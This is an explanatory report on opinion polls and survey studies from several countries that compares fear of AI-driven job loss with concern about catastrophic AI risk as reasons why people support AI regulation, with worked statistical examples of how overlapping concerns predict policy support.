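# Job-loss fear and catastrophic-risk concern as reasons for supporting AI regulation

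## What are the two concerns, and what would show that one of them drives support?

Governments are deciding how tightly to control artificial intelligence (AI), and in several countries a large part of the public wants them to act. Two prominent reasons they might have are fear that AI will destroy jobs and concern that it could escape human control or cause death on an enormous scale. Many people have both worries. Which one does more to produce support for regulation matters to campaigners, who have to choose what to talk about, and to legislators, who might write a different law for voters afraid of unemployment than for voters afraid of extinction. The question is hard to answer, partly because survey questions often don't clearly separate the two worries, and partly because the more common worry may not be the one that distinguishes a law's supporters from its opponents.

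### Worry about work

Job-loss concern is the worry that AI will destroy jobs, whether one's own or other people's. A translator who expects to lose her clients has a self-interested worry. A pensioner who expects mass unemployment among the young is worried about the country or society, which political scientists call a sociotropic worry. Sociotropic worry can be much more common than self-interested worry. When Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) surveyed people in the United States and Germany, a majority saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to overall employment, but only a quarter worried about their own prospects. King's College London's *AI and the future of work* reports a gap in the same direction for Britain.

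Surveys ask about job loss in different ways, and the difference matters. The survey behind *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), on American attitudes to AI, asked people to imagine that they had trained for a profession, liked it, and now found the job under threat from AI. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues asked people in the United States, Germany and Italy how AI would change the number of jobs. This second question measures expectation rather than worry, since a person could expect fewer jobs and welcome the free time. Most people who expect large job losses are probably not pleased about them, but treating their answers as worry is still an assumption.

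The distinction between personal and national worry comes from research on elections. In 1979, Kinder and Kiewiet reported in *Economic Discontent and Political Behavior* that personal economic grievances had hardly any influence on how Americans voted in congressional elections between 1956 and 1976. Voters seemed to judge the national economy instead. If opinion on AI works in a similar way, worry about the country's jobs could matter more for support for regulation than worry about one's own job. Such worry need not be altruistic, since a person may fear a national slump because she expects it to reach her eventually. Lockerbie points out that several later writers took the finding as a sign of altruism, although Kinder and Kiewiet had tried hard to prevent that reading.

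It is still unclear which concern drives support for AI regulation. Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, argue that both probably shape people's views on it. Churchill, Vromen and Ruppanner (2025), in *Policy interventions for the future of work*, note that most research on attitudes to technological change has looked only at people's own risk, so worry about wider risks has been studied less.

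### Worry about catastrophe

Catastrophic-risk concern is the worry that AI could escape human control, cause mass death or end humanity. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) classes risks as catastrophic when their consequences would be widespread, severe and difficult to reverse. Its most extreme example is loss of control over artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that matches or substantially exceeds the best human performance across important fields.

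Specialists use "loss of control" in a fairly exact sense. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others think the whole scenario is implausible.

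Deliberate misuse is a different danger. If a terrorist group uses an AI system to help it make a biological weapon, the system has done what its users wanted. Bengio and colleagues therefore put biological weapons under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions. They put effects on the labour market under a third heading, systemic risks, which come from the wide deployment of AI across the economy. Worry about misuse counts as catastrophic-risk concern when the feared harm is mass death, so worry about scams or faked images does not count.

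Ordinary respondents appear to distinguish between the danger of people misusing AI and the danger of AI itself. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a comment from the computer scientist Brian O'Neill that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. A pollster who asks only whether AI is "dangerous" will count both groups together, along with people who are thinking of something else.

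That last problem affects academic work too. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) measured perceived risk by averaging answers to four statements. The first was that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and the other three were that it may harm the respondent personally, people in the United States, and future generations. Only the first is clearly about catastrophe. None mentions jobs, but someone who expects to lose her job to AI could reasonably agree with the other three.

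The two concerns can also overlap. Bengio and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, where AI systems undermine human oversight, from passive loss of control, where people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they no longer steer society. Someone who fears that machines will do all the work and make all the choices is worried about both employment and control, and making her pick one would be artificial.

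### Support for what?

"Regulation" covers policies with little in common beyond a government doing something about AI. The questions that researchers put to people fall roughly into five groups:

- General regulation. The question is whether AI needs rules, or whether the government should step in, with few details. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, list some of the choices hidden behind such a question, including whether to put innovation or safety first and whether to trust public oversight or industry self-regulation.
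- Workplace rules and help for workers. Churchill and colleagues sort these into investment (education and retraining), steering (taxes on technology companies, limits on working hours) and compensation (unemployment benefits, a basic income).
- Testing and audits. Developers would have to check their systems for dangerous abilities, report incidents, or meet safety standards that an independent body sets.
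- A slowdown, which reduces the pace of AI development.
- A ban, which forbids building a stated kind of system.

The policies on the list are not neatly ordered from mild to strict. A tax on robots falls on employers and need not affect a company that trains frontier models. Compulsory testing could delay that company's next release without saving any jobs.

Support for slowing AI is easy to confuse with support for banning it, but people answer questions about the two differently. The headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* was that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Bullock and colleagues also measured the two separately. Their slowdown questions covered public campaigns and government regulation to slow AI down, and their ban questions covered AI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train it, and sentience in machines. The last has no obvious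 connection with safety, so even a score for "support for bans" can mix motives.

### Counting fears, and comparing people who hold them

Researchers have four kinds of evidence: how common a concern is, how well it predicts support for a policy, whether raising it changes support, and whether it makes people act or vote.

The simplest evidence is a count of the people who have each concern. It shows how many people a message about that concern might appeal to, but not what they want done. It also doesn't show salience, which is how high people rank an issue among the problems they want dealt with. Someone can tell a pollster that she is very worried about AI and jobs but not think about it between polls.

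To see whether a concern predicts support, a researcher compares support among people who have the concern with support among people who do not. This comparison can give a very different result from the count. Suppose 1,000 people answer a survey about a proposed AI law, and 695 support it.

| Invented survey of 1,000 people | Number | Support the law | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear job losses | 900 | 630 | 70% |
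| Do not fear job losses | 100 | 65 | 65% |
| Fear catastrophe | 400 | 340 | 85% |
| Do not fear catastrophe | 600 | 355 | 59% |

Fear of job losses is more than twice as common as fear of catastrophe, but it barely predicts whether someone supports the law. It is shared by 630 of the 695 supporters (91%) and 270 of the 305 people who do not support the law (89%). A campaigner who asked only supporters about their worries would very likely conclude that jobs explained the law's popularity, because she would not see that other people fear job losses almost as often. Fear of catastrophe predicts support better, since 49% of supporters have it and only 20% of the rest. The correlation with support, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, is about 0.03 for fear of job losses and 0.27 for fear of catastrophe.

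Some of that difference reflects how common the fear of job losses is, rather than how the fear affects support. When nine in ten people share a worry, it can explain little of the variation in support. Even if the gap for jobs were 26 points instead of 5, matching the gap for catastrophe, the correlation would be only about 0.17. The estimate is also imprecise because only one person in ten is left for comparison. In a real random sample of this size, the 5-point gap would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so it would be indistinguishable from zero.

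This is close to the real situation. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), eight in ten Americans thought the government should prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. So the difficulty may apply to both concerns.

A weak predictor can still be an important cause. Suppose everyone in a country feared for jobs and most people backed an AI law for that reason. Job fear would not predict who supported the law, but the law would lose most of its support if that fear vanished. Asking how strongly people worry, not just whether they do, partly solves this problem. The survey behind *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* used a seven-point scale from "not at all" to "extremely" concerned, which distinguishes between people who would give the same answer to a yes-or-no question.

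In the table, 900 people fear job losses and 400 fear catastrophe, so at least 300 must fear both. Most people in the catastrophe row therefore also fear job losses. To separate the two concerns, a researcher must measure both and run a regression, a calculation that compares people who are alike on one concern but differ on the other.

### From a correlation to a motive

Even a strong, well-measured correlation between a fear and support for regulation can have several explanations. General unease about technology, or distrust of AI companies, might produce both. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), which maps how people's answers correlate, reports that those who fear uncontrollable AI also tend to worry more about misinformation and about insufficient regulation. Worrying about insufficient regulation is nearly the same as wanting more regulation, so it is hard to say that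 the fear came first.

Support for regulation may also make people more likely to express concern about AI. Someone who already wants tighter limits on technology companies has a reason to agree when a pollster suggests that AI could be catastrophic. Jacobs (2026) encountered a similar problem with jobs in *What is Work For?*. Workers who thought AI was more likely to automate their job would accept a lower guaranteed income to leave it, but Jacobs concedes that pessimism might explain both their willingness to accept less and their expectations about AI.

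In *Retrospective Economic Judgments Predict Individual-Level Changes in Vote Preference in the US*, Bai and Federico followed the same people over time and found that their judgments of the national economy predicted later changes in their vote. A similar study of AI could test whether fear at one date predicts a later change in support for regulation, and whether support predicts a later change in fear. That would narrow the possible explanations, though an event between the two dates could still change both fear and support.

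A survey experiment randomly assigns what people read, so it can establish a role for self-interest that a simple correlation cannot. Heinrich and Witko showed some people news about technology and routine work, others news about technology and white-collar work, and a placebo group neither. If people react more strongly to news about their own type of job, self-interest is part of the reason.

Experiments also have a weakness, because the message they show people may do more than raise fear. The pessimistic statement that Battiston and colleagues tested forecast fewer jobs and worse conditions, but it also promised policies to protect workers. It raised demand for government intervention, and either the forecast or the promise could have caused that. Where nearly everybody already fears for jobs, a warning may add little to that fear, so a small effect would not prove that the fear is unimportant.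 When a worry is that common, a better test is to reduce it and see whether support falls. Arntz and colleagues came close to this test. They gave people scientific information about automation, which reduced their concerns and shifted their policy preferences in opposite directions depending on their prior beliefs.

Most surveys don't measure whether people act on their views. In a discussion paper that has not been peer reviewed, Battiston and colleagues offered people real petitions on Change.org. Almost 43% said they would sign one, but about 3% did. The study's political messages also changed which policies people favoured while making them less inclined overall to sign any petition, so a message can shift people's preferences without making them more willing to act.

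Votes are better evidence that people care about AI than of why they care. According to ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), a Hebrew report on the American midterm elections of November 2026, 56% of voters in exit polls called AI and data centres a decisive or major factor in their choice. That figure combines voters who fear extinction, voters who fear losing their jobs, and voters who object to a noisy data centre nearby.

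## Which concern is more common, and which do people put first?

Large majorities of Americans have both concerns, and most of the latest national polls find that worry about jobs is more common. That lead is less secure than it looks in the headline figures, because it depends heavily on how pollsters word each question. When people have to choose between the two, the results range from a near tie to a lean towards the economy.

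### The figures from autumn 2026

Ipsos surveyed 4,506 American adults online for Reuters over six days ending on 5 October 2026, including 3,526 registered voters. According to Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*, 84% of those voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, and 62% said it could get out of control and risk the future of humankind. The second figure was about the same in August 2025, and Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported nearly the same share for a similar question, whether AI could threaten civilisation.

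The 22-point gap is large, but the statement about workers is much easier to accept. Someone who thinks a few translators will lose clients to AI can call it a threat to workers. Agreeing with the other statement requires believing both that AI could escape control and that humankind's future would then be at stake. Voters also readily called other things threats to American workers: competition from foreign workers (74%), large corporations (73%) and illegal immigration (60%). AI still scored ten points higher than foreign competition, so the easy wording probably doesn't explain all of its 84%.

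AP-NORC, the polling centre of the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, found no such gap. From 24 to 28 September 2026, it asked 2,140 adults how important various aims should be in the government's approach to AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reported that about eight in ten thought keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many thought the same of protecting workers. Only about half gave that much importance to technological innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

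But the tie is weak evidence about what people fear. A person who thinks AI will never escape human control can still want the government to make sure of it. People could also rate every aim as extremely important, so they did not have to choose between them. The tie may be a better guide to what they want the government to do.

Polls that ask about both concerns are hard to find outside the United States. The most recent foreign figure comes from Russia, where the popular-science site Naked Science and the polling company Russian Field surveyed 1,800 adults online between 3 and 6 November 2026. They asked whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that 18% called the fears definitely justified and 41% somewhat justified. These add up to 59%, which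 the newspaper rounds up to "more than 60%". The share rose with age, from 49% of people under 30 to 68% of those over 60. The 59% total is close to the American 62%, but the Russian question didn't mention any danger to humankind.

### How wording changes the order

Other pairs of questions give very different gaps from the one in the October Reuters/Ipsos poll. The table below compares ten results. The job figures include one from Gallup (2026) and two from earlier Reuters/Ipsos polls, reported in OODA Loop's *Americans fear AI permanently displacing workers, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds* and The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out of work* (2026). Quinnipiac asked about job opportunities in March 2026 and about human survival that September. eWeek's *Most Americans Now Say AI Will Do More Harm Than Good* gives the March result for people's own jobs. The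 figure for likely extinction comes from a survey of 3,008 registered voters, reported in The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).

| What people agreed with | Concern | Source and sample | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is a threat to American workers | Jobs | Reuters, October 2026, voters | 84% |
| AI will reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years | Jobs | Gallup, 2026, adults | 79% |
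| Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | Catastrophe | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026, adults | 73% |
| Concerned that AI will put too many people out of work permanently | Jobs | OODA Loop, August 2025, adults | 71% |
| AI is likely to reduce job opportunities | Jobs | Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026, adults | 70% |
| AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind | Catastrophe | Reuters, October 2026, voters | 62% |
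| AI could put someone in my household out of work | Jobs | The Star, June 2026, adults | about half |
| Very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | Catastrophe | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026, adults | 38% |
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI could make my own job obsolete | Jobs | eWeek, March 2026, employed adults | 30% |
| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | Catastrophe | The Argument, May–June 2026, voters | 27% |

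The job figures range from 30% to 84% and the catastrophe figures from 27% to 73%, so either concern can appear more common depending on which questions are compared. In the Reuters/Ipsos polls of 2026, more people thought AI could endanger humankind than worried about it putting someone in their household out of work. In Quinnipiac's polls, slightly more people were concerned about human survival than expected fewer job opportunities, but the two questions were asked six months apart, and reports of runaway AI agents may have raised the later figure.

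Answers about jobs depend heavily on whose job the question is about. Quinnipiac's respondents were more than twice as likely to expect fewer opportunities for people in general as employed respondents were to fear for their own position. Answers about catastrophe depend on whether the question is about what "could" happen or what is "likely". *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity. Only about a quarter of The Argument's voters thought extinction likely. These findings are compatible, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can think that it could happen but probably won't.

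Ipsos's own polls suggest how much the wording of the job question matters. In August 2025 it asked about AI "putting too many people out of work permanently", which is much harder to agree with than the later wording, "a threat to American workers". Job worry led worry about humankind by only about nine points then, compared with 22 in October 2026. Some of that growth may be real, since the share of Americans whom Gallup found expecting fewer jobs rose from 73% to 79% between 2025 and 2026. But that six-point rise is only about half the 13-point rise in the Reuters/Ipsos job figure, so perhaps half of the Reuters/Ipsos increase came from the new wording.

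A change in wording can also look like a change in opinion. In April 2025 Noble Predictive Insights polled registered voters for the American news service The Center Square, asking whether they worried about losing their job to AI. About 40% did, according to Rowland's *Most Americans Want Government To Regulate Artificial Intelligence*. In June 2026 The Center Square's *Poll: 70% of Americans 'concerned' AI will take jobs* reported a figure of 70%. Fear for one's own job probably did not rise that fast. In the later poll 72% of people aged 65 and over were concerned, though many of them must be retired, and The Center Square describes their worry as covering the jobs of "others in the community".

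This may also explain why polls differ on which age group worries most. YouGov (2026) found in May that young adults were more likely than older ones to worry that AI would replace jobs they depend on. In The Center Square's June poll, people under 30 were slightly less worried than people over 65.

### Making people choose

The Center Square's April 2025 poll is unusual because it made people choose between the two concerns while also choosing a policy. Noble Predictive Insights surveyed 2,527 registered voters between 15 and 18 April and offered them five answers:

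- AI threatens humanity, and the federal government must regulate the industry (33%).
- AI will destroy many jobs but does not threaten humanity, and the industry needs federal regulation (31%).
- The government should not regulate the industry but should help people who lose their jobs to AI (13%).
- The government should not regulate the industry, and existing unemployment programmes are good enough (7%).
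- Not sure (14%).

Supporters of regulation therefore split almost evenly between the first two answers. In a random sample of this size, a two-point gap is too small to distinguish from a tie.

A voter who feared both catastrophe and job loss had to choose the first answer, because the second says that AI is not a threat to humanity. The 33% may therefore include many people who worry more about work. A voter who wanted regulation because of deepfakes or privacy had no suitable answer. The results therefore don't show that half of supporters were moved by catastrophe and half by jobs. Voters also couldn't say that AI threatens humanity and that the government should leave it alone, so the question can't show whether people with that fear are more likely to want regulation. The 31% is easier to interpret, because these voters wanted federal regulation while choosing an answer that explicitly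 denied any threat to humanity. A large part of the support for regulation therefore did not depend on catastrophic-risk concern.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) reports that voters, when asked directly which worried them more, leaned towards AI disrupting the economy over AI falling out of human control. The article gives no percentages, so the lean could be slight. "Disruption in the economy" could also include a stock-market crash or higher prices, not only lost jobs.

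The other option was narrower than catastrophic-risk concern because it left out deliberate misuse. When Quinnipiac asked in September 2026 which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Some of the 52% presumably had biological weapons or something equally deadly in mind, while others may have meant lesser harms. People who most fear deadly misuse cannot say so when a pollster offers only "AI falling out of human control" as the alternative to economic disruption.

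When a poll offers a longer list of concerns, the ranking depends on what else is listed. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a poll in which job loss came third, at 21%, behind two options about electricity: 29% were most concerned about higher costs and 24% about blackouts. Open questions avoid this problem, but the answers often concern neither jobs nor catastrophe. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* groups worries that people described in their own words, and recurring themes include deepfakes, disinformation and the decline of human skills.

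None of these questions was about supporters' main reason for wanting regulation. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 adults from August 2025 comes closer because it named purposes regulation might serve. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports that 68% thought the government should regulate AI to ensure public safety and 61% to ensure economic stability. Safety came out ahead, unlike in most of the comparisons above. But "public safety" could cover anything from self-driving cars to human extinction, and respondents could agree with both statements.

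A concern can also be common without being a priority. In The Argument's survey, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. While 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, 25% thought so and still left AI out of their top two, so only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI that high. That is roughly one in 14 of those who thought extinction likely, hardly more than among everyone else, so expecting extinction seems to have made almost no difference to how high people ranked AI.

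The results were very different in the November midterm exit polls, where most voters called AI and data centres at least a major factor. A real rise over five months may explain part of the difference, but the exit polls asked voters about AI and data centres directly, whereas The Argument's respondents could choose only two issues.

### How many people hold both concerns?

Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times story on the AP-NORC poll, said his main concern was the loss of jobs, including his own. He also brought up *The Terminator*, a film in which robots turn on people, and said he did not know where AI would end up. The published results of these polls don't show how many people have both worries, but we can use them to calculate limits on that number.

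In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters agreed with one statement and 62% with the other. These shares add up to 146%, so at least 46% of voters, and at most 62%, agreed with both. The overlap would be about 52% if the two answers were unrelated, but it is probably higher, because people who are uneasy about AI in one respect tend to be uneasy about it in others. By the same calculation, at least about 60% of adults in AP-NORC's poll gave high importance to both human control and protecting workers.

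These limits imply that between 22% and 38% of voters in the Reuters/Ipsos poll saw AI as a threat to workers but did not say it could endanger humankind. At most 16% said it could endanger humankind but did not see it as a threat to workers, so more than seven in ten of those who saw a danger to humankind must also have seen a threat to workers.

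## Do people who hold either concern more strongly want stricter rules?

People who see AI as more dangerous want stricter rules. In the most detailed American study, perceived danger predicted support for slowdowns and bans better than age, income, politics or trust did. People who worry more about jobs also tend to want restrictions, though there is less evidence for this. No published study seems to have measured both concerns clearly and compared them on the same policy question, so it is still unknown which one predicts support better.

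### Perceived danger and support for slowdowns and bans

The American study, by Bullock and colleagues, used the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which 1,099 adults answered online between May and July 2023. Respondents rated each statement about risk or policy from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

The researchers measured support for a slowdown and support for bans by averaging three answers for each. One of the slowdown statements was worded against regulation, so they scored it in reverse. Average support was 4.79 for slowdowns and 4.71 for bans, both a little above the midpoint of 4.

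Perceived risk was measured as average agreement with the four statements about extinction and other harm. People agreed most that AI may harm future generations (5.07) and least that it is likely to cause extinction (3.86).

Bullock and colleagues then added predictors in three stages to see how much better each stage explained people's answers. They began with age, sex, income, education, ethnicity, political orientation and how often people came across AI. Together these explained 8% of the variation in support for a slowdown and 6% of the variation in support for bans. Adding trust in government, in AI companies and in AI technology raised the figures to 28% and 20%. Adding perceived risk raised both to 46%. The table shows the standardised coefficients before and after that last step.

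| Predictor | Slowdown, before | Slowdown, after | Bans, before | Bans, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technology | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | – | 0.49 | – | 0.59 |
| Variation explained | 28% | 46% | 20% | 46% |

Among people alike in every other measured respect, those who scored one standard deviation higher on perceived risk (1.6 points on the seven-point scale) rated their support for a slowdown about 0.8 points higher and their support for bans about 1 point higher.

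The jump to 46% understates how well perceived risk predicts support, because a predictor that enters last can explain only what the others have left over. On its own it would explain 36% of the variation in support for a slowdown and 41% for bans. (Its correlations with the two are 0.60 and 0.64, and a single predictor explains the square of its correlation.)

These results can't be used to rank the two concerns, because the risk index mixes extinction with other harms and has no statement about jobs. Answers to its four statements are also closely correlated, so it would be hard to tell which one matters even by analyzing each statement separately. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer a set of questions, was 0.88, which implies an average correlation of about 0.65 between any two statements.

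Bullock and colleagues report no such analysis, and neither does Sentience Institute, the research organisation that runs the survey. Its write-up gives the share of people who agreed with each statement: 48% thought AI likely to cause human extinction, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans, and 69% supported a six-month pause. It doesn't give the overlap between the 48% and the 63%. The survey data are public, so someone could check whether the extinction statement predicts support for a ban better than the other three do. That would be useful, but it wouldn't show whether fear of job loss predicts support.

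### What two polls add

The best recent evidence on jobs is a CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults, conducted between 16 and 18 September 2026. Concern that AI will take jobs was "especially pronounced" among people who wanted the government to restrict AI rather than promote it, but the published article gives no percentages for this comparison, so it's unclear how large the gap is. The article also doesn't make the same comparison for the fear that AI models will act on their own to harm people, which most respondents shared. That fear could be just as pronounced among people who want restrictions, or more so.

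A poll from the University of Massachusetts Amherst has the opposite gap. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025) report that in April 2025, 56% of Americans worried that AI would threaten the future of humanity, and 58% agreed that the government should strictly regulate it. They don't report how many people held both views. The overlap could be anywhere from 14% to 56% of the public, so between a quarter and all of those who feared for humanity may have wanted strict regulation.

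In the poll, Democrats were somewhat more likely than Republicans to fear for humanity (60% against 53%) and to want strict regulation (66% against 54%). Once Eichen and colleagues controlled for ideology, income, education and other characteristics, party made no significant difference to views on regulation. But ideology and party overlap a great deal in the United States, so their effects are hard to separate. The same problem arises with job-loss fear and catastrophic-risk concern, which also overlap.

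### How overlapping fears share the credit

Suppose a survey finds that catastrophic-risk concern correlates with support for a law at 0.45 and job-loss concern at 0.40, while the two concerns correlate with each other at 0.60. (All three numbers are invented.) The concerns look almost equally good as predictors. With two predictors, the standardised coefficient of the first is

β₁ = (r₁ − r₁₂ × r₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

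where r₁ is the first predictor's correlation with support, r₂ is the second's, and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. This gives:

- Catastrophic-risk concern: (0.45 − 0.60 × 0.40) / (1 − 0.60²) = 0.21 / 0.64 = 0.33
- Job-loss concern: (0.40 − 0.60 × 0.45) / (1 − 0.60²) = 0.13 / 0.64 = 0.20

The subtraction in the top line removes the part of each correlation that the other concern could account for. Because the concerns overlap so much, a difference of 0.05 between the correlations becomes a difference of 0.13 between the coefficients.

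Dropping jobs from campaign leaflets on the basis of the coefficients alone would be rash. Together the two concerns explain about 23% of the variation in support, but catastrophic-risk concern alone explains only 7 percentage points of that and job-loss concern alone only 3. The other 13 points reflect what the two concerns have in common and cannot be assigned to either one. The gap between the coefficients is also barely larger than its margin of error in a random sample of 1,000 people.

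Poor measurement can make one concern look more important than the other when both matter equally. Suppose both concerns correlate with support at 0.45, and with each other at 0.60. In a regression that includes both, each should have a standardized coefficient of 0.28. If a survey measures catastrophic-risk concern perfectly but measures job-loss concern with one vague question, so that 40% of the variation in the job answers is noise, the coefficients are about 0.37 and 0.18. Catastrophic-risk concern then seems to matter about twice as much as job-loss concern. Swapping the quality of the two measures would reverse the result. A study that ranks the two concerns therefore has to measure both about equally well.

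### Two studies that come close

The regression that comes closest to answering this question is from Croatia. In *Attitudes, Risks and Regulation*, Palić, Belić and Mišetić (2026) studied 418 people aged 18 to 64 and found that "labour-market risk" and "technological risk", entered separately, both predicted support for regulation. In their model, a man with average scores on everything had a 67% chance of counting as a supporter. That chance rose to 77% if his labour-market risk score was one standard deviation higher, and to 74% if his technological risk score was. These increases correspond to odds ratios (the factors by which the odds of support rise) of 1.63 and 1.39. Their margins of error overlap heavily, so the sample is too small to show that labour-market risk is the stronger predictor.

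The comparison was unfair in any case, because the scale for technological risk measured reluctance to change one's own body, such as by controlling devices by thought, gaining above-average physical abilities, or being frozen in the hope of later revival. Someone can refuse an implant without fearing that AI will kill anyone. In this sample, people who were more open to such changes saw more labour-market risk, so the two risk measures were negatively correlated. Actual concern about catastrophic risk would probably be positively correlated with worry about jobs.

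The measure of support also favoured people worried about their jobs, who would be expected to agree with one of its two statements. That statement called for stricter regulation to protect workers' rights and keep labour-market inequality from growing. The other expressed concern about the misuse of AI. Respondents counted as supporters if their combined score on the two statements was at least 8 out of 10.

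Palić and colleagues seem to have interpreted their strongest predictor, "AI optimism" (odds ratio 1.92), backwards when they conclude that Croatians who welcome AI also want it regulated. The variable is based on one statement, that AI will create more jobs than it eliminates. In the survey, 14% of respondents agreed and 47% disagreed, for an average of 2.5 out of 5. The article reports an average of 3.5 for optimism, which is what reversing the answers would produce. If the answers were reversed, high scorers were pessimistic about jobs, and the study has two overlapping measures of job-loss concern, both of which predict support for rules that protect workers.

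*Understanding support for AI regulation* uses a German telephone survey of 1,506 people aged 14 and over, which the polling company Forsa carried out for the government in June 2023. The researchers fitted a Bayesian network, which links each answer to the others that help predict it. About 90% of respondents wanted legal requirements for AI, and support hardly varied with fear of uncontrollable AI. The probabilities in the study imply support of roughly 91% among people who strongly agreed that they feared it and 88% among those who strongly disagreed.

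The same fear made a large difference to how strict people wanted the rules to be. Among those who strongly agreed, 48% thought the European Union's planned AI rules were not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed. In a country where almost everyone wants some law, a question about whether AI should be regulated at all will miss this. (The study credits the fear with 88% of the variation in views on the EU rules. That is presumably a share of what the network can predict, since the published probabilities imply that the fear explains only about 9% of who chose "not strict enough".)

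The German survey had no matching question about fear of job loss. It asked people who saw AI at least partly as a risk to explain why in their own words, and the survey team recorded who mentioned lost jobs or dehumanised workplaces and who mentioned a loss of control, autonomy or freedom. Neither theme explained any measurable part of support for legal requirements. But about 90% of this group supported the requirements, so there was little variation to explain, and people who saw AI purely as an opportunity were not asked the question.

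The two themes also barely predicted who found the EU rules too weak, although answers to the direct question about uncontrollable AI had predicted this well. Whether someone mentions a fear on the telephone is probably a crude measure of how strong that fear is.

### Unease, and belief in AI's power

A general unease about AI could produce both fears and also support for regulation. The survey behind *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* asked Americans about eight worrying uses of AI, including a threatened job, a robot that recommends cancer treatment, and automated calls that trick people into giving away their credit card details. The answers were consistent enough to combine into a single scale, whose alpha of 0.87 implies an average correlation of about 0.46 between any two worries. People who fear for their jobs thus tend to have other worries about AI as well. CBS News similarly found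 that respondents who thought AI would take jobs were more pessimistic about other aspects of it.

If unease about AI produced the two fears and support for regulation, a regression would split its influence between the fears, with more going to the one whose question measured unease better. Researchers could test for this by asking about a harm that the policy does nothing to prevent. If dislike of AI-generated music predicted support for compulsory safety testing as strongly as fear of catastrophe did, unease would be the better explanation. But a correlation of 0.46 means that two worries share only about a fifth of their variation, so they could still be largely separate concerns.

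The common cause could also be a belief about what AI can do. Even a calm person who expects AI to outperform people at nearly everything has reason to fear both job losses and a loss of human control. The Croatian results fit this explanation better than one based on general unease, since people who thought AI tools improved scientists' work saw more labour-market risk.

### Distrust of companies

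People who distrust AI companies may want them regulated whatever they think about extinction or employment. In the AIMS data, people who trusted the companies more tended to support a slowdown less, even after Bullock and colleagues controlled for perceived risk. But distrust doesn't fully explain the link between perceived risk and support. The correlation between perceived risk and support for a slowdown was 0.60, and the coefficient was still 0.49 after controlling for trust and the other characteristics. For bans, the corresponding figures were 0.64 and 0.59.

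Holding trust fixed may even hide part of the effect of fear. If someone stops trusting the people who build AI because she concludes it could kill her, her distrust is part of how fear leads her to support stricter rules. Bullock and colleagues suggest the reverse, that trust in companies matters mainly because it lowers perceived risk. The link between trust and support for bans disappeared once they added perceived risk to their model. Both accounts fit a survey that questioned people only once.

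Trust in government had almost no correlation with support for a slowdown (−0.05), but its coefficient was 0.23 once the researchers held other kinds of trust fixed. People who trust the government also tend to trust AI companies and AI technology, and those kinds of trust are associated with less support, which hides the positive link in the simple correlation. A job-loss question could likewise show little correlation with support but turn out to matter in a fuller model.

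Distrust of companies doesn't predict support for regulation everywhere. Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 and found no significant link between trust in technology firms and agreement that AI requires regulation. Occupation made no significant difference either. Perceived risk did make a significant difference, with people who rated AI as a high risk scoring 0.63 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who rated it as a low one. The wording of the question may explain the contrast with the American study, because someone who trusts AI companies can accept that they need rules and still object to slowing them down. Lundgren and Tallberg measured risk in general terms, so they can't separate fear for jobs from fear of catastrophe.

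### Asking about fear and policy in the same survey

Some people agree with most survey statements, which can create a link between fear and support for regulation in the results. The AIMS respondents included some of these people. Sentience Institute reports that 71% supported government regulation that slows AI, while 37% agreed with a statement opposing it. These figures add up to 108%, so some respondents must have agreed with both statements.

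The habit of agreeing with statements may be one reason why perceived risk predicted support for bans better than support for a slowdown. Agreeing raised a person's score on all four risk statements and all three ban statements but lowered it on one of the three slowdown statements, so the habit would inflate the link with bans more. A more obvious explanation is that the ban questions deal with AI smarter than humans, which has more to do with extinction than with employment.

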